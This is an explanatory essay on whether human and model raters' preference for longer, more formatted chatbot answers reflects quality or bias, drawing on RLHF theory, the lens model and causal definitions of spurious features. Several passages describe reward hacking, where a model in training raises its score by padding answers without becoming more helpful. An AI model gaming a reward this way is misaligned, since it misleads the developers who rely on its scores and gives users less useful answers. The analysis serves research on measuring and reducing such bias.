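# Whether length and polish are legitimate signals of answer quality or biases

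## How answers are compared, and what length and polish mean

Companies that build chatbots on large language models (programs that generate text a word fragment at a time) improve them partly by asking people to read two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Developers then train the model to write more answers like the ones these raters picked. Raters tend to pick longer answers and those with more formatting, and researchers have disagreed about why since at least 2023. Raters may be rewarding fuller information and easier reading, or just the appearance of a good answer. This matters because developers train the next model to produce whatever raters reward.

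A small example shows the problem. Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024), in *PARIKSHA*, a comparison of 30 language models in ten Indian languages, included the question "What is the difference between a debit card and a credit card?" Suppose one chatbot answers it in 40 words:

> A debit card takes money from your bank account when you pay. A credit card lets you borrow from the issuer up to a limit and repay later, with interest on whatever you have not repaid by the due date.

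Suppose a second chatbot writes 300 words under four headings. It defines each card, lists the differences in bullet points, and advises which to use. Two of its points are new. Credit card repayments can affect the holder's credit record, and a fraudulent charge on a debit card takes the holder's own money out of the account while the bank investigates. The rest restates the question and gives the two definitions, then repeats them in a closing summary.

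A rater may pick the 300-word answer because its point about fraud is useful and the headings make that point easy to find. Or the rater may skim both answers and pick the one that looks thorough. Both could be true of the same choice, and the developers record only which answer the rater picked.

### From choices to scores

Watts and colleagues recruited raters who worked on smartphones. Each rater saw a question and two answers with the models' names hidden, chose A, B or a tie, and gave a spoken reason. Three people judged every pair and the majority decided; three different votes counted as a tie. The team showed a tenth of the pairs again with the answers swapped to check for consistency, and ranked the models using the Elo system used in chess.

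Some projects also ask raters how much better the winning answer is. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected more than 40,000 rated pairs for NVIDIA on a scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). Three to five raters judged each pair and gave a written reason of one or two sentences. The team averaged the three ratings that agreed most and discarded the pair if those three still differed by more than two points. Such ratings still lose much of the rater's judgment. Oprea and Bâra (2026) point out in *Preference learning in shades of gray* that a rater weighs correctness, safety, politeness, clarity and more, while the model in training receives a single signal.

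Developers need a score for answers that no rater has seen. They get it from a reward model, which is usually a language model that they have altered to output one number for a question and an answer. A formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 connects scores to choices:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the answers, $r$ is the score, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. The left side is the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 for $y_1$ gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so it stays the same if the same number is added to the score of every answer to a question.

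Developers train the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. This means minimising the sum of $-\log\sigma(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-))$ over all pairs, where $y^+$ is the answer the rater chose and $y^-$ is the other. The penalty for one pair is 0.69 when the scores are equal, 0.31 when the chosen answer scores 1 higher, and 1.31 when it scores 1 lower.

That sum doesn't include the rater's reason for choosing an answer, so a feature like layout can affect the reward. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 pairs from Skywork, a collection that many reward models learn from. When only one answer had list formatting, it was chosen 65.5% of the time. (They describe the choices as human, though Wang and colleagues note that Skywork combines data from human and model raters.) A reward model that could detect only whether an answer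 had a list would best fit those choices by scoring the answer with the list $\ln(0.655/0.345)$, or about 0.64, higher. The difference would be the same whether raters liked the lists or the models that write lists also happened to write better answers.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) puts the score to work. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, describe the usual sequence. Developers first train a language model on example answers, then train a reward model on preferences. After that the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the language model to raise the scores. Pushed without restraint, this can produce repetitive or bizarre text that happens to score well, so the objective also contains a penalty for straying from the starting model:

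$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The trained model is $\pi$, the starting model is $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probabilities that one gives to possible answers lie from those of the other. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. This objective has an exact solution, which Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, take as the starting point of their analysis:

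$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose the starting model would write an answer with a list and the same answer without one equally often, and the reward model gives the list its lead of 0.64. With $\beta=1$ the solution makes the list version 1.9 times as likely as the plain one, which matches the odds in the original choices. With $\beta=0.1$ it makes the list version about 600 times as likely. A real training run need not get as far as this solution, but the arithmetic explains how a moderate lean among raters could become a near-constant habit in a model. (Answers did grow longer in all three settings where Singhal and colleagues ran PPO.)

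Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same target without a separate reward model. Solving the last formula for $r$ gives $\beta\log(\pi^{*}/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the question. That term cancels in the Bradley–Terry difference, so developers can train the language model directly on chosen and rejected answers, using the model's own probabilities in place of the score. If the chosen answers are longer on average, DPO can learn to favour length, just as a reward model can.

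Human ratings are slow and expensive, so researchers often use another language model to compare answers. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes the common methods. A prompt supplies the question, the answers and the criteria, and the judge outputs a score (from 1 to 10, say), a yes or no, or a choice between two answers. The choice may allow a tie, and some prompts split ties into "both good" and "both bad". A judge that chooses between two answers takes both as input at once, whereas a reward model scores each separately. Developers then report a win rate, the share of questions on which the judge picks their model's answer over a fixed competitor's. Watts and colleagues gave GPT-4 the same pairs as their human raters and found that it declared ties less often.

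### Length, verbosity and polish

Length is the number of words or tokens (the word fragments that language models process) in an answer. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, a 2026 paper, counts characters instead. All three can be measured from the answer alone.

Verbosity is length beyond what the request calls for, so measuring it requires reading the question. Wang and colleagues instructed their raters to mark each answer from 1 (succinct) to 5 (verbose) against the length they expected from the prompt. If the prompt is a yes-or-no question, "yes" is succinct, while "yes" followed by a restatement of the question and an explanation is verbose. The 300-word answer about bank cards would probably get a 5. If the user had asked for a full comparison, including fees, fraud protection and effects on a credit record, the same 300 words might get a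 3, and the 40-word answer would lose marks for missing information.

Under the guide, raters give the top verbosity mark, a 5, whether the extra length comes from repetition or from "rich and insightful detail", so a high mark can reflect detail that a reader is glad to have but did not ask for. For this reason, the mark stays out of the final ranking in most cases. Raters should penalise irrelevant detail as a failure of clarity and missing information as a failure of completeness, and let length decide only when two answers tie on everything else. But they should generally prefer an answer that paragraphs, lists or tables make more readable. Raters may not have followed these instructions.

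Polish covers an answer's layout, headings, lists, fluent wording and confident tone, as distinct from its content. Researchers usually measure the parts that a program can count. *Debiasing Reward Models*, for example, counts line breaks, exclamation marks and the asterisks that produce bold text. Fluency and confidence are harder to count, and counting asterisks doesn't show whether a heading is helpful.

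Bharadwaj and colleagues separate the features by rewriting an answer to change one while keeping the rest the same, as far as possible. In their layout example, a sentence naming three benefits of exercise becomes a numbered list of the same three, which changes the polish but hardly changes the length. Their length example is less controlled. It expands a 10-word sentence on exercise into 41 words of stiff, wordy prose that also recommends at least 30 minutes a day and mentions resistance training. Because the added text is part padding and part information, it is hard to say what a rater who picked the longer version would be responding to.

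In ordinary use, length and polish tend to appear together. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert prints two explanations of RLHF from two versions of the same model, Tülu 3. The version trained only on example answers writes four paragraphs of plain prose. The version also trained with DPO writes a longer answer with five numbered points, bold labels, and separate lists of applications and challenges, although Lambert judges the information in the two to be similar. He uses the word "chattiness" to cover growing length, heavy formatting, emojis and bullet points. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* likewise groups length with tone, layout and hedging under presentation. Grouping these features is convenient for describing a style, but it hides the possibility that headings help a reader while extra words do not.

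### The preference and the explanations for it

People tend to choose longer answers, though how strongly varies a good deal with the data. In a large collection of conversations that Anthropic released for training, Oprea and Bâra found that chosen answers averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940, a difference of less than 2%. Lambert reads the results of Arena, a site where visitors compare answers from competing models, as evidence that average users often prefer longer, complete answers to terse ones. Individual raters also differ in how much weight they give length.

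Models that stand in for raters also show this tendency. On the rewritten pairs that Bharadwaj and colleagues made, such models favoured the list version 89.5% of the time and the wordier version 60.1% of the time. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) took pairs from Arena in which people had chosen the shorter, plainer answer, and checked whether five reward models scored that answer higher. Four did so in only 20% to 36% of pairs and the fifth in 51%, where chance would give 50%. The test is deliberately one-sided because it leaves out every pair in which people preferred the longer answer, but it shows that these reward models often score longer, more formatted answers higher when people had rejected them.

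Many researchers who work on reward models consider the preference for longer answers a bias. According to *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025), raters may unconsciously associate longer answers with better or more comprehensive ones, and the reward model then scores wordy answers higher. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) emphasizes that people often find complex answers hard to evaluate. Longer answers tend to receive higher ratings, so a language model in training can raise its score by writing more without becoming more helpful or accurate. On this view, developers should remove the influence of length.

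The opposing view is that length and polish go with things readers rightly value. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) call length "only the surface factor" and argue that it affects a judge's choice mainly through the amount of information in an answer. Lambert writes that "style is intertwined with what the information is," and he counts making a model more enjoyable to use as a real gain. On this view, correcting for length would throw away part of what raters were trying to reward.

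A middle position holds that length matters in some contexts and is noise in others. Singhal and colleagues, whose results critics of RLHF often cite, allow that length "may be a legitimate feature to optimize for" because longer answers may be more informative. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) proposes a way to remove the influence of length but leaves open whether human preference is independent of it, since users sometimes explicitly ask for detail and often rate a thorough explanation above a vague one. Lamparth and colleagues also treat features like length as partly informative about quality. They stress that preferences alone cannot settle the question, because many scoring rules fit the same choices, and a feature that merely accompanies quality can look identical in the data to one that contributes to it.

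## When a feature of an answer is evidence of quality and when it is a bias

If length matters in some contexts and is noise in others, we need a way to tell those contexts apart. Length can correlate with quality for three different reasons, and ratings may look much the same whichever one applies.

Sometimes length is part of quality. A user who asks for a five-minute wedding speech needs about 650 words, and a 200-word speech, however witty, leaves more than three minutes to fill.

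More often, length matters only because it takes words to state the facts a reader needs. Instructions for bleeding a radiator have to tell the reader to turn off the heating, find the valve, hold a cloth under it, open the valve until water comes out, and close it again. The reader wants these five steps and doesn't care how many words they take.

Length can also accompany quality without contributing to it. Suppose a company's larger model answers more accurately than its smaller one and also ends every answer with a paragraph offering further help. Its answers will be better and longer, but the last paragraph is of no use to the reader.

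### Testing the relation by editing the answer

A causal diagram draws an arrow from each cause to its effect. Let $L$ be length, $Q$ quality, $F$ the useful facts in an answer, and $W$ the writer, meaning the person or model that produced it. The diagrams are then:

$$\text{part: } L\to Q \qquad\quad \text{vehicle: } L\leftarrow F\to Q \qquad\quad \text{companion: } L\leftarrow W\to Q$$

The vehicle and companion diagrams have the same shape, since in both a single cause raises length and quality. But the facts are in the text, so an editor who keeps cutting must eventually remove some of them, while cutting doesn't change what the writer knows.

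Adding 100 words of repetition to the radiator instructions would not improve them, and might make them worse because the reader would have more to search through. Padding would help only the speech, because it has to fill five minutes, and only until it reached that length.

Deleting the step about closing the valve would shorten the instructions by a few words, but a reader who followed them would end up with water on the floor. The larger model's offer of further help is longer and could be deleted without any loss to the reader.

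Finally, we can set the five steps as a numbered list without changing a word. Any change in how well readers manage the job must then come from the layout. If they follow the list more reliably, the layout directly improves the answer's quality. If they only rate the list higher, the layout affects the rating but not the quality. Length bias works the same way, with padding raising an answer's rating without improving the answer.

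Real answers mix these relations. In the 300-word answer about bank cards, the words about fraud add a useful fact, but the closing summary doesn't. The instruction "Make this answer longer" can therefore produce different results, depending on which words the editor adds. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024), which presents a method for finding out what reward models respond to, accepts some of this ambiguity as unavoidable and recommends making the instruction more specific. Deletion is similarly imprecise. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes training reward models on answers that a language model has made worse in one respect that matters. Ideally nothing else would change, but no one can achieve this exactly, so the rewrites are approximations.

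Joshi, Pan and He (2022) draw a related distinction for text classifiers in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*. In film reviews, the word "Titanic" may be correlated with praise because famous films attract good reviews, but replacing it with another title doesn't change the reviewer's opinion. Removing the word "not" can reverse a review's meaning, though the word doesn't determine the opinion by itself. They describe the difference with two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that an example with the feature and the label would lose the label if the feature changed. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that an example with neither would gain the label if the feature were added. Both probabilities are low for "Titanic", while only the probability of necessity is high for "not".

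In the radiator example, length, like the word "not", is necessary but not sufficient. The five steps can't fit into ten words, but another 100 words will rarely fix bad instructions. Removing the influence of length may therefore make a model less accurate. When Joshi and colleagues removed a necessary feature from a model's internal representation of the text, its accuracy fell significantly. They tested negation and overlapping words on models of that time, not length in chatbot answers, so their result suggests a risk but doesn't show how much accuracy would fall here.

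Correlation alone can't show whether a feature affects quality. In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) imagines restaurant reviews in which diners tend to praise pizza and criticize sushi. The word "pizza" then predicts a good review, even though changing the dish in a sentence doesn't change its sentiment. He also constructs a case in which changing a word does alter the sentiment, but the word doesn't correlate with sentiment because the sentences containing it are evenly split between positive and negative. Similarly, if half of all questions call for a short answer and half for a long one, length may not correlate with quality overall, even though the wrong length makes any answer worse.

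### The lens model

A rater can't run these edits on every answer and has to judge from what is visible. Psychologists have a standard way to describe such judgments, called the lens model. *Brunswik's Lens Model* (Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, 2025) says that Egon Brunswik developed it for visual perception from an idea of his colleague Fritz Heider, and that Kenneth Hammond applied it to clinical judgment in 1955. In the model, people use cues to infer something they can't observe directly, called the criterion. Cue validity, which Brunswik called "ecological validity", is the strength of the relation between a cue and the criterion. Cue utilisation is the strength of the relation between a cue and the person's judgment. Achievement is the correlation between the judgments and the criterion.

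In Hammond's study, ten clinical psychologists estimated the IQ of 78 patients from four factors in the patients' responses to the Rorschach inkblot test. The median correlation between a psychologist's estimates and the patients' scores on a standard IQ test was 0.47. Hammond could also compare how strongly each factor correlated with IQ to how much each psychologist relied on it.

Raters can judge the quality of a chatbot answer by cues such as length, headings and a confident tone. Their reliance on length is a bias only if they give it more weight than its validity as a sign of quality warrants.

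When one cue is unavailable, people can also use another in its place. *Brunswik's fundamental principle explained* (Scholten, Schumacher and Kelber, 2026) gives the example of a tourist guessing the heights of skyscrapers. If another building blocks the view, the tourist can't count the floors but may still recall how tall buildings in that district usually are. Similarly, a rater who can't check a medical claim may judge the answer by how thorough it looks.

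The lens model equation, which Scholten and colleagues set out, divides achievement $r_a$ into parts:

$$r_a = R_i R_e G + \sqrt{1-R_i^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\;C$$

A researcher fits one linear formula that predicts the criterion from the cues and another that predicts the judgments from the same cues. $R_e$ and $R_i$ measure how well the two formulas fit, and $G$ is the correlation between their predictions. $C$ is the correlation between what the formulas leave unexplained. If the researcher includes only length and headings as cues, whatever a rater learned by reading the answer will show up in $C$.

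There is reason to expect raters to overuse length. Scholten and colleagues report that in experiments where people learn to predict an outcome from several cues, beginners tend to rely at first on the most noticeable cues rather than the most valid ones. Length and layout are easier to notice than a missing step. Participants in those experiments learn after each prediction whether they were right, and they come to weight the cues more accurately. People who rate chatbot answers usually don't find out whether the answer they chose was correct, so they have less chance to adjust.

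Readers may also have formed their habits in a different setting. *Probabilistic functionalism as a limiting condition for robustness* stresses that the statistical relations between cues and properties hold within a given setting, and that people tune their judgments to that setting. Someone who writes a long letter by hand has spent time on it, so its length may indicate the writer's effort. A language model can produce another 200 words with almost no effort. A reader who learned the value of length from human writing could therefore give it too much weight in a model's answers, although the experiments on cue learning did not test this.

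### The rater who reads in a hurry

Some weight on length is still reasonable if the rater can't read carefully. Let quality $Q$ and length $L$ both have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, with a correlation of 0.5. The rater reads the answer and forms an impression $S=Q+e$, where $e$ is random error with variance $s^2$, unrelated to quality or length. The rater wants the estimate $aS+bL$ that comes closest to $Q$ on average, in the sense of the smallest mean squared error. The best weights satisfy

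$$a(1+s^2)+0.5\,b=1,\qquad 0.5\,a+b=0.5,$$

and solving for them gives

$$a=\frac{0.75}{0.75+s^2},\qquad b=\frac{0.5\,s^2}{0.75+s^2}.$$

A hurried rater with $s^2=1$ makes the best estimate of quality by putting a weight of 0.43 on their own reading and 0.29 on length. For a careful rater with $s^2=0.1$, the weights are 0.88 and 0.06. A rater who could read quality without error should ignore length.

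Suppose one answer has average length and a reading of 1, and another has a reading of 0 but is two standard deviations longer than average. The hurried rater should estimate their quality at 0.43 and 0.57, respectively, and pick the longer one. The careful rater, given the same readings, should estimate 0.88 and 0.12 and pick the shorter one.

The benefit of using length also shrinks as the rater reads more carefully. Using length cuts the hurried rater's mean squared error from 0.50 to 0.43, but the careful rater's only from 0.091 to 0.088. The benefit can disappear if the rater overestimates how closely length is related to quality. A hurried rater who believes the correlation is 0.8, when it is 0.5, will put a weight of 0.59 on length and 0.26 on the reading. The error is then 0.52, slightly worse than if the rater had ignored length. That rater has a length bias in the strict sense,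 because the weight on length is greater than its relation to quality justifies.

The example also shows why a correlation between ratings and length is weak evidence of bias. Better answers in this example tend to be longer, so even a perfect reader's ratings would have a correlation of 0.50 with length. The careful rater's correlation is 0.52, although that rater gives length a weight of only 0.06, and the hurried rater's is 0.66. The hurried rater's achievement, which is the correlation between ratings and actual quality, is 0.76. When length is the only cue counted in the lens model equation, 0.33 of this comes from the term for length and 0.43 from the term for everything else the rater noticed.

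Reber and colleagues ran into the same problem with reward models. Subtracting the average score of short answers from that of long ones doesn't isolate the effect of length, because the two groups also differ in other ways. They instead asked GPT-4o to rewrite each answer, changing only one attribute, for instance making a short answer long. But GPT-4o also made changes it wasn't asked for, such as correcting typing errors. So they had it rewrite each rewrite to restore the original attribute, then compared the two rewritten versions, since both had gone through the same correction.

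To check the method, they added typing errors to film reviews that began with a vowel. A simple comparison of averages, and a comparison using only one rewrite, wrongly suggested that an opening vowel lowered a reward model's scores. The double rewrite gave an estimated effect near zero. For leading reward models of 2024, it gave much smaller estimates of the effect of length than the comparison of averages did. They concluded that "length bias" in rewards might be mainly an artifact of the simpler measurement.

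That conclusion assumes that the side effects of rewriting are the same in both directions and so cancel out, which is doubtful for length. A model told to lengthen an answer may well add facts, and one told to shorten it may remove some. The smaller effect also doesn't show whether the remaining influence of length is justified.

### When a feature is spurious

Researchers often call length a spurious feature without saying exactly what that means. Lamparth and colleagues give a definition. Let $R(x,y)$ be the true quality of answer $y$ to question $x$, as opposed to the score $r$ from a reward model. Choose a list of features $\phi_1,\dots,\phi_K$, such as length and confidence, and a distribution $\mu$ that fixes how often each question and answer occurs. Their condition for feature $i$ to be spurious at $\mu$ amounts to

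$$\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[R\mid x,\phi_1,\dots,\phi_K\big]=\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[R\mid x,(\phi_j)_{j\neq i}\big].$$

Feature $i$ is "structurally relevant" if knowing it changes the expected quality of an answer for someone who already knows the question and all the other features on the list.

Whether length meets this condition depends on the answers in the collection. In the radiator example, say each correct step is worth one point and takes 20 words. If the collection contains unpadded answers with three, four or five steps, they have 60, 80 or 100 words, so length predicts the score exactly and is structurally relevant. If every answer instead has all five steps and 0, 50 or 100 words of padding, they all score 5, so length predicts nothing and is spurious, even though the question, the reader and the scoring are the same. In a mixed collection, with every combination of steps and padding equally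 common, length has a correlation of 0.37 with quality. The longer of two answers is then more likely to be better than worse, but length is a weak guide.

Whether length is spurious also depends on which other features are listed. If the list includes the number of correct steps, length becomes spurious in the mixed collection, because the steps already determine the score. Among the unpadded answers, we can't ask whether length is spurious, because all answers with the same number of steps have the same length. Lamparth and colleagues rule out such cases by assuming that each feature can vary while the others stay fixed. They admit that text often violates this assumption. For example, a very short answer has no room for many exclamation marks, headings or bullet points.

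Joshi and colleagues found a similar dependence when they measured how much models relied on a feature. They trained RoBERTa-large to decide whether one sentence follows from another, then tested it on pairs in which the sentences share most of their words but the second does not follow from the first. It was right on 94% of such pairs from its usual data, but on only 56% of those from a set built to be hard. The harder set also required understanding grammar that was rare in the usual data, so reliance on shared words can't fully explain the low score. A test that pads answers can mislead in the same way if the padding is also clumsy or wrong.

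The definition is stated in terms of associations, but Lamparth and colleagues regard the causal version as the basic one. In that version, a feature is spurious if it has no direct effect on quality. The two versions agree only under strong assumptions. Lamparth and colleagues think length contributes to quality directly, by making an answer more comprehensive, and is also linked to it through habits such as hedging. Because of the direct contribution, their definition will usually class length as relevant. But it classifies each feature as a whole, so it can't separate useful words from padding.

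### Good evidence and safe targets

People in this dispute often confuse two questions. The first is whether knowing the length of an existing answer improves a judge's estimate of its quality. The second is whether a model's answers get better when training makes them longer.

The larger model's closing paragraph passes the evidence test but fails the training test. A judge comparing answers from the two models can use the paragraph to tell which model wrote which answer, but training the smaller model to add it wouldn't make that model's answers more accurate. A feature can also fail the evidence test and pass the training test. Suppose no answer in the radiator collection includes a warning to let the water cool first. A judge can't use the warning to rank those answers, but a model that learned to include it would give better instructions.

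When a longer answer is better because of what the extra words contain, the training test can go either way. A model rewarded for longer radiator instructions might add a missing step or repeat the steps it already has, and padding is often easier. Rewarding length is safer when the request is for a speech of a set length, provided the reward stops rising at that length.

The hurried rater's rule shows what can go wrong. Suppose developers build a reward from the same weights, 0.43 on a noisy reading of quality and 0.29 on length. A model can then raise its score by 0.29 by adding one standard deviation of padding. If padding unrelated to quality raises the variance of length from 1 to 4, the correlation between length and quality falls from 0.5 to 0.25. The best weight for the hurried rater falls too, from 0.29 to about 0.06 for the same number of extra words. Length was useful evidence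 partly because no one had been trying to increase it. (The mathematics of selection, in "What happens when training optimises the preference", takes this further.)

A hurried rater can be right to use length as a sign of quality, and a developer can still be wrong to build that rater's choices into a reward. Hu and colleagues claim that length influences judges mainly through the information an answer contains. Their claim is about answers that already exist, while the longer answers Singhal and colleagues report were produced by PPO training, so both findings can be correct. Lamparth and colleagues similarly distinguish the answers developers use to check a reward model from the answers a trained model later writes.

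### Whether preference defines quality

All of this assumes that quality is something other than the ratings. Lens model studies usually have an independent measure of the criterion. Hammond had IQ scores. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* describes, as its example, a study in which physicians judged the severity of Hodgkin's disease from biopsy slides, and the researcher compared their survival estimates with how many months each patient lived. Most chatbot answers have no such measure, so someone could object that quality is just whatever users prefer. On that view, if users prefer longer answers, then longer answers are better, and a "length bias" in preferences is impossible.

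For some requests, this objection is nearly right. If someone asks for a poem and prefers the longer of two, a developer has little basis for saying the shorter one was better. The objection is also a useful check on developers who might treat their own taste for short answers as the standard.

Defining the better answer as the one people choose fails as a general definition, because people often choose an answer because of a belief about it, and that belief can be wrong. Suppose a user picks the longer radiator instructions because they look complete, follows them, and finds that they leave out closing the valve. The user would take the choice back. The choice was a guess about which answer would work, but under this definition it could not be wrong. The definition also leads to a contradiction when a rater picks one answer and then picks the other after seeing the same pair in the opposite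 order, since each answer would be better than the other.

What people say they want doesn't always match how they rate answers. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed data from late 2023 in which 1,396 people said how much seven attributes, such as factuality, mattered to them and then rated 29,347 answers. Features the survey hadn't asked about, including length and formatting, correlated with the ratings at least as strongly as computed measures of the seven attributes did. People may have been swayed by things they don't care about, but the computed measures may also have been poor. People who prioritised an attribute did favour answers from models that other participants perceived as strong on it. People who asked for shorter answers in their written comments gave length less weight in their ratings, so at least some of that weight reflects a real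 difference in taste.

A defender of the objection can appeal to considered preference, defining the better answer as the one the user would choose if they knew the relevant facts and had time to check. The user is still the judge but can now make mistakes. This definition also fits the example of the hurried rater. If length is only a sign of quality, its best weight falls towards zero as reading improves. If the user also values length for its own sake, say by 0.1 per standard deviation, that 0.1 remains, and the total weight would fall from 0.39 for the hurried rater to 0.16 for the careful one and 0.10 with perfect reading. Researchers could in principle separate these two reasons for preferring length by giving raters more time and better means of checking, then measuring how much of the preference remains.

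A rater with an hour to spare won't mind reading a long answer as much as an ordinary user would. Considered preference should therefore mean what a user would prefer if they knew the relevant facts but were still in a hurry. Someone must also decide which facts are relevant, and a developer could dismiss any unwelcome preference as uninformed. If a user's preference reverses after they learn a particular fact, that is better evidence of a mistake than the developer's opinion.

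Well-informed people may also disagree. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study in which three psychiatrists rated identical mental health responses using the same scoring guide. Their agreement was only 0.09 to 0.30 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Interviews showed that consistent differences between them came from incompatible clinical frameworks, not carelessness. More checking might not have resolved these differences, and questions like these may have no single ranking of answers by quality against which to measure a bias.

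## Whether longer answers are preferred for the information they add

People who defend the preference for longer answers usually argue that longer answers contain more information, which readers want. On this view, raters choose the longer answer for its content rather than its length.

The argument fails if the extra words are repetition or add things the reader has no use for, or if the rater never read them. It also fails if the added information is false, a possibility it leaves out.

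### How much more a longer answer contains

To find out what length adds, Hu and colleagues had a 2023 version of GPT-4 answer the 805 requests in AlpacaEval, a common test set for chatbots, under five different word limits. They estimated the information in the answers by their von Neumann entropy, a measure of variety. It is $-\sum_i \lambda_i\log\lambda_i$, where the $\lambda_i$ add up to 1 and are the shares of a language model's internal representation of a text that lie along different directions. A text that keeps returning to the same few ideas should have low entropy. GPT-4 also compared each answer with a standard answer that it had written without a word limit, and these standard answers averaged 364 words.

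| Average words | Entropy per answer | Win rate against the standard answers |
|---|---|---|
| 146 | 0.506 | 20.7% |
| 355 | 0.576 | 47.3% |
| 541 | 0.605 | 62.6% |
| 708 | 0.622 | 71.2% |
| 913 | 0.635 | 67.0% |

Measured by entropy, the longer answers contained more information, but the gain from each added word shrank quickly. An extra 100 words raised the entropy by about 0.034 between the two shortest sets and by only 0.006 between the two longest. When GPT-4 judged the answers, the win rate rose with length up to about 700 words and then fell, although the entropy was still rising.

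### Desirability and information mass

Hu and colleagues explain win rates by splitting the quality of an answer $y$ to a request $x$ into two parts:

$$Q(y\mid x)\;\propto\;D(y\mid x)+H(y\mid x)$$

$D$ is desirability, the probability that the judge will accept the answer. It depends on things like correctness, consistency and the absence of abusive language, and by definition it doesn't depend on length. $H$ is information mass, the amount of information in the answer given the request, which they measure by entropy. They have no such measure for desirability. Instead they vary it by giving GPT-4 different instructions, then have GPT-4 compare the resulting answers with its standard ones. A win rate of 50% would mean that the instruction made no difference.

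They designed one set of instructions to lower desirability while keeping the entropy about the same. GPT-4 had to write answers that were biased, self-contradictory, illogical or abusive, or that digressed into trivia and anecdotes. All of these won far less than half of their comparisons, while instructions to be relevant or logical raised the win rate above half. The team also pasted each standard answer three times in a row, which added length but no information. The tripled answers won less than half the time.

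Other instructions changed the amount of information. GPT-4's answers won 16.0% of comparisons when it was told to give "the most crucial points only" and 65.8% when it was told to cover all relevant aspects thoroughly. Hu and colleagues use these results to argue that length affects preferences mainly through the information it adds.

The tripled answers are the best evidence that longer answers are preferred for the information they add, because tripling increased length without adding information. GPT-4 was clearly not judging by length alone. But three identical copies are easy to spot, whereas ordinary padding rewords what the answer already contains. And when Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model, was the judge, the tripled answers had a significantly higher win rate. Weaker judges seem to rely more on length, much as the hurried rater would be expected to. The instruction to be thorough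 can't settle the question, since it makes answers both longer and more informative.

The wandering answers had about as much entropy as the standard answers and still lost, presumably because their information was irrelevant. Entropy therefore doesn't measure the information readers want, and relevance has to count as part of desirability. This makes the theory hard to refute, because greater information mass can explain a longer answer's win and lower desirability can explain its loss. Hu and colleagues attribute the fall beyond 700 words to lower desirability, but they have no independent measurement to support this.

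Most of these tests used only models as judges, but 25 researchers and professionals from the tech industry, all with expertise in language models, also compared some of the answers. They chose the concise answers 10.8% of the time, even less often than GPT-4 did, and the detailed ones 61.6% of the time. The team then replaced the standard answers with ones about as long as the answer under test. The win rate of the concise answers rose to 29.6%, and that of the detailed answers fell to 56.0%, so matching the lengths removed only part of the advantage of detail. People didn't judge the tripled or the wandering answers, so the results don't show whether length alone would sway them.

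Hu and colleagues found a similar split in models trained on preferences. DPO lengthened the average answer of the largest Tülu 2 model from 184 words to 267. DPO also raised the model's win rate by 8.3 percentage points against the standard answers and by 7.0 points against answers of matching length. For the smallest model, the gains were 4.7 and 3.2 points.

### Exam answers marked against a key

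If raters reward length for the information it adds, then words that add no information should not raise a rating. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) provides some evidence from exams. Two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, answered 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations. Each model ran at low, medium and high reasoning effort (roughly, how much computation it spends before it answers). All six configurations then marked every answer, using the official solution and marking criteria where the examiners had published them.

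Longer answers to the same question tended to score higher. For each judge, Lin computed the rank correlation between length and score within every question, and the medians ranged from 0.60 to 0.74. These correlations alone suggest a strong preference for length, but Sonnet's answers scored almost the same as Luna's on average despite being about 2.3 times as long. Luna's averaged about 230 characters and 0.868 of full marks, and Sonnet's averaged about 520 characters and 0.875.

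This example shows how both results can be true. Suppose a question is worth one mark for each of four points, and a terse writer and a wordy writer each submit three answers.

| Writer | Points covered | Characters | Share of full marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terse | 2 of 4 | 110 | 0.50 |
| Terse | 3 of 4 | 230 | 0.75 |
| Terse | 4 of 4 | 350 | 1.00 |
| Wordy | 2 of 4 | 250 | 0.50 |
| Wordy | 3 of 4 | 520 | 0.75 |
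| Wordy | 4 of 4 | 790 | 1.00 |

Across all six answers, the rank correlation between length and score is 0.72. Both writers need more characters to cover more points, so a longer answer is usually more complete. But the wordy writer averages 520 characters to cover the same points that the terse writer covers in 230, and both have an average score of 0.75.

Another comparison supports Lin's explanation of the exam results. Luna's average score rose from 0.790 to 0.934 as its reasoning effort increased, while the average length of its answers hardly changed. At high effort, its 234-character answers scored 0.055 higher than Sonnet's 538-character answers.

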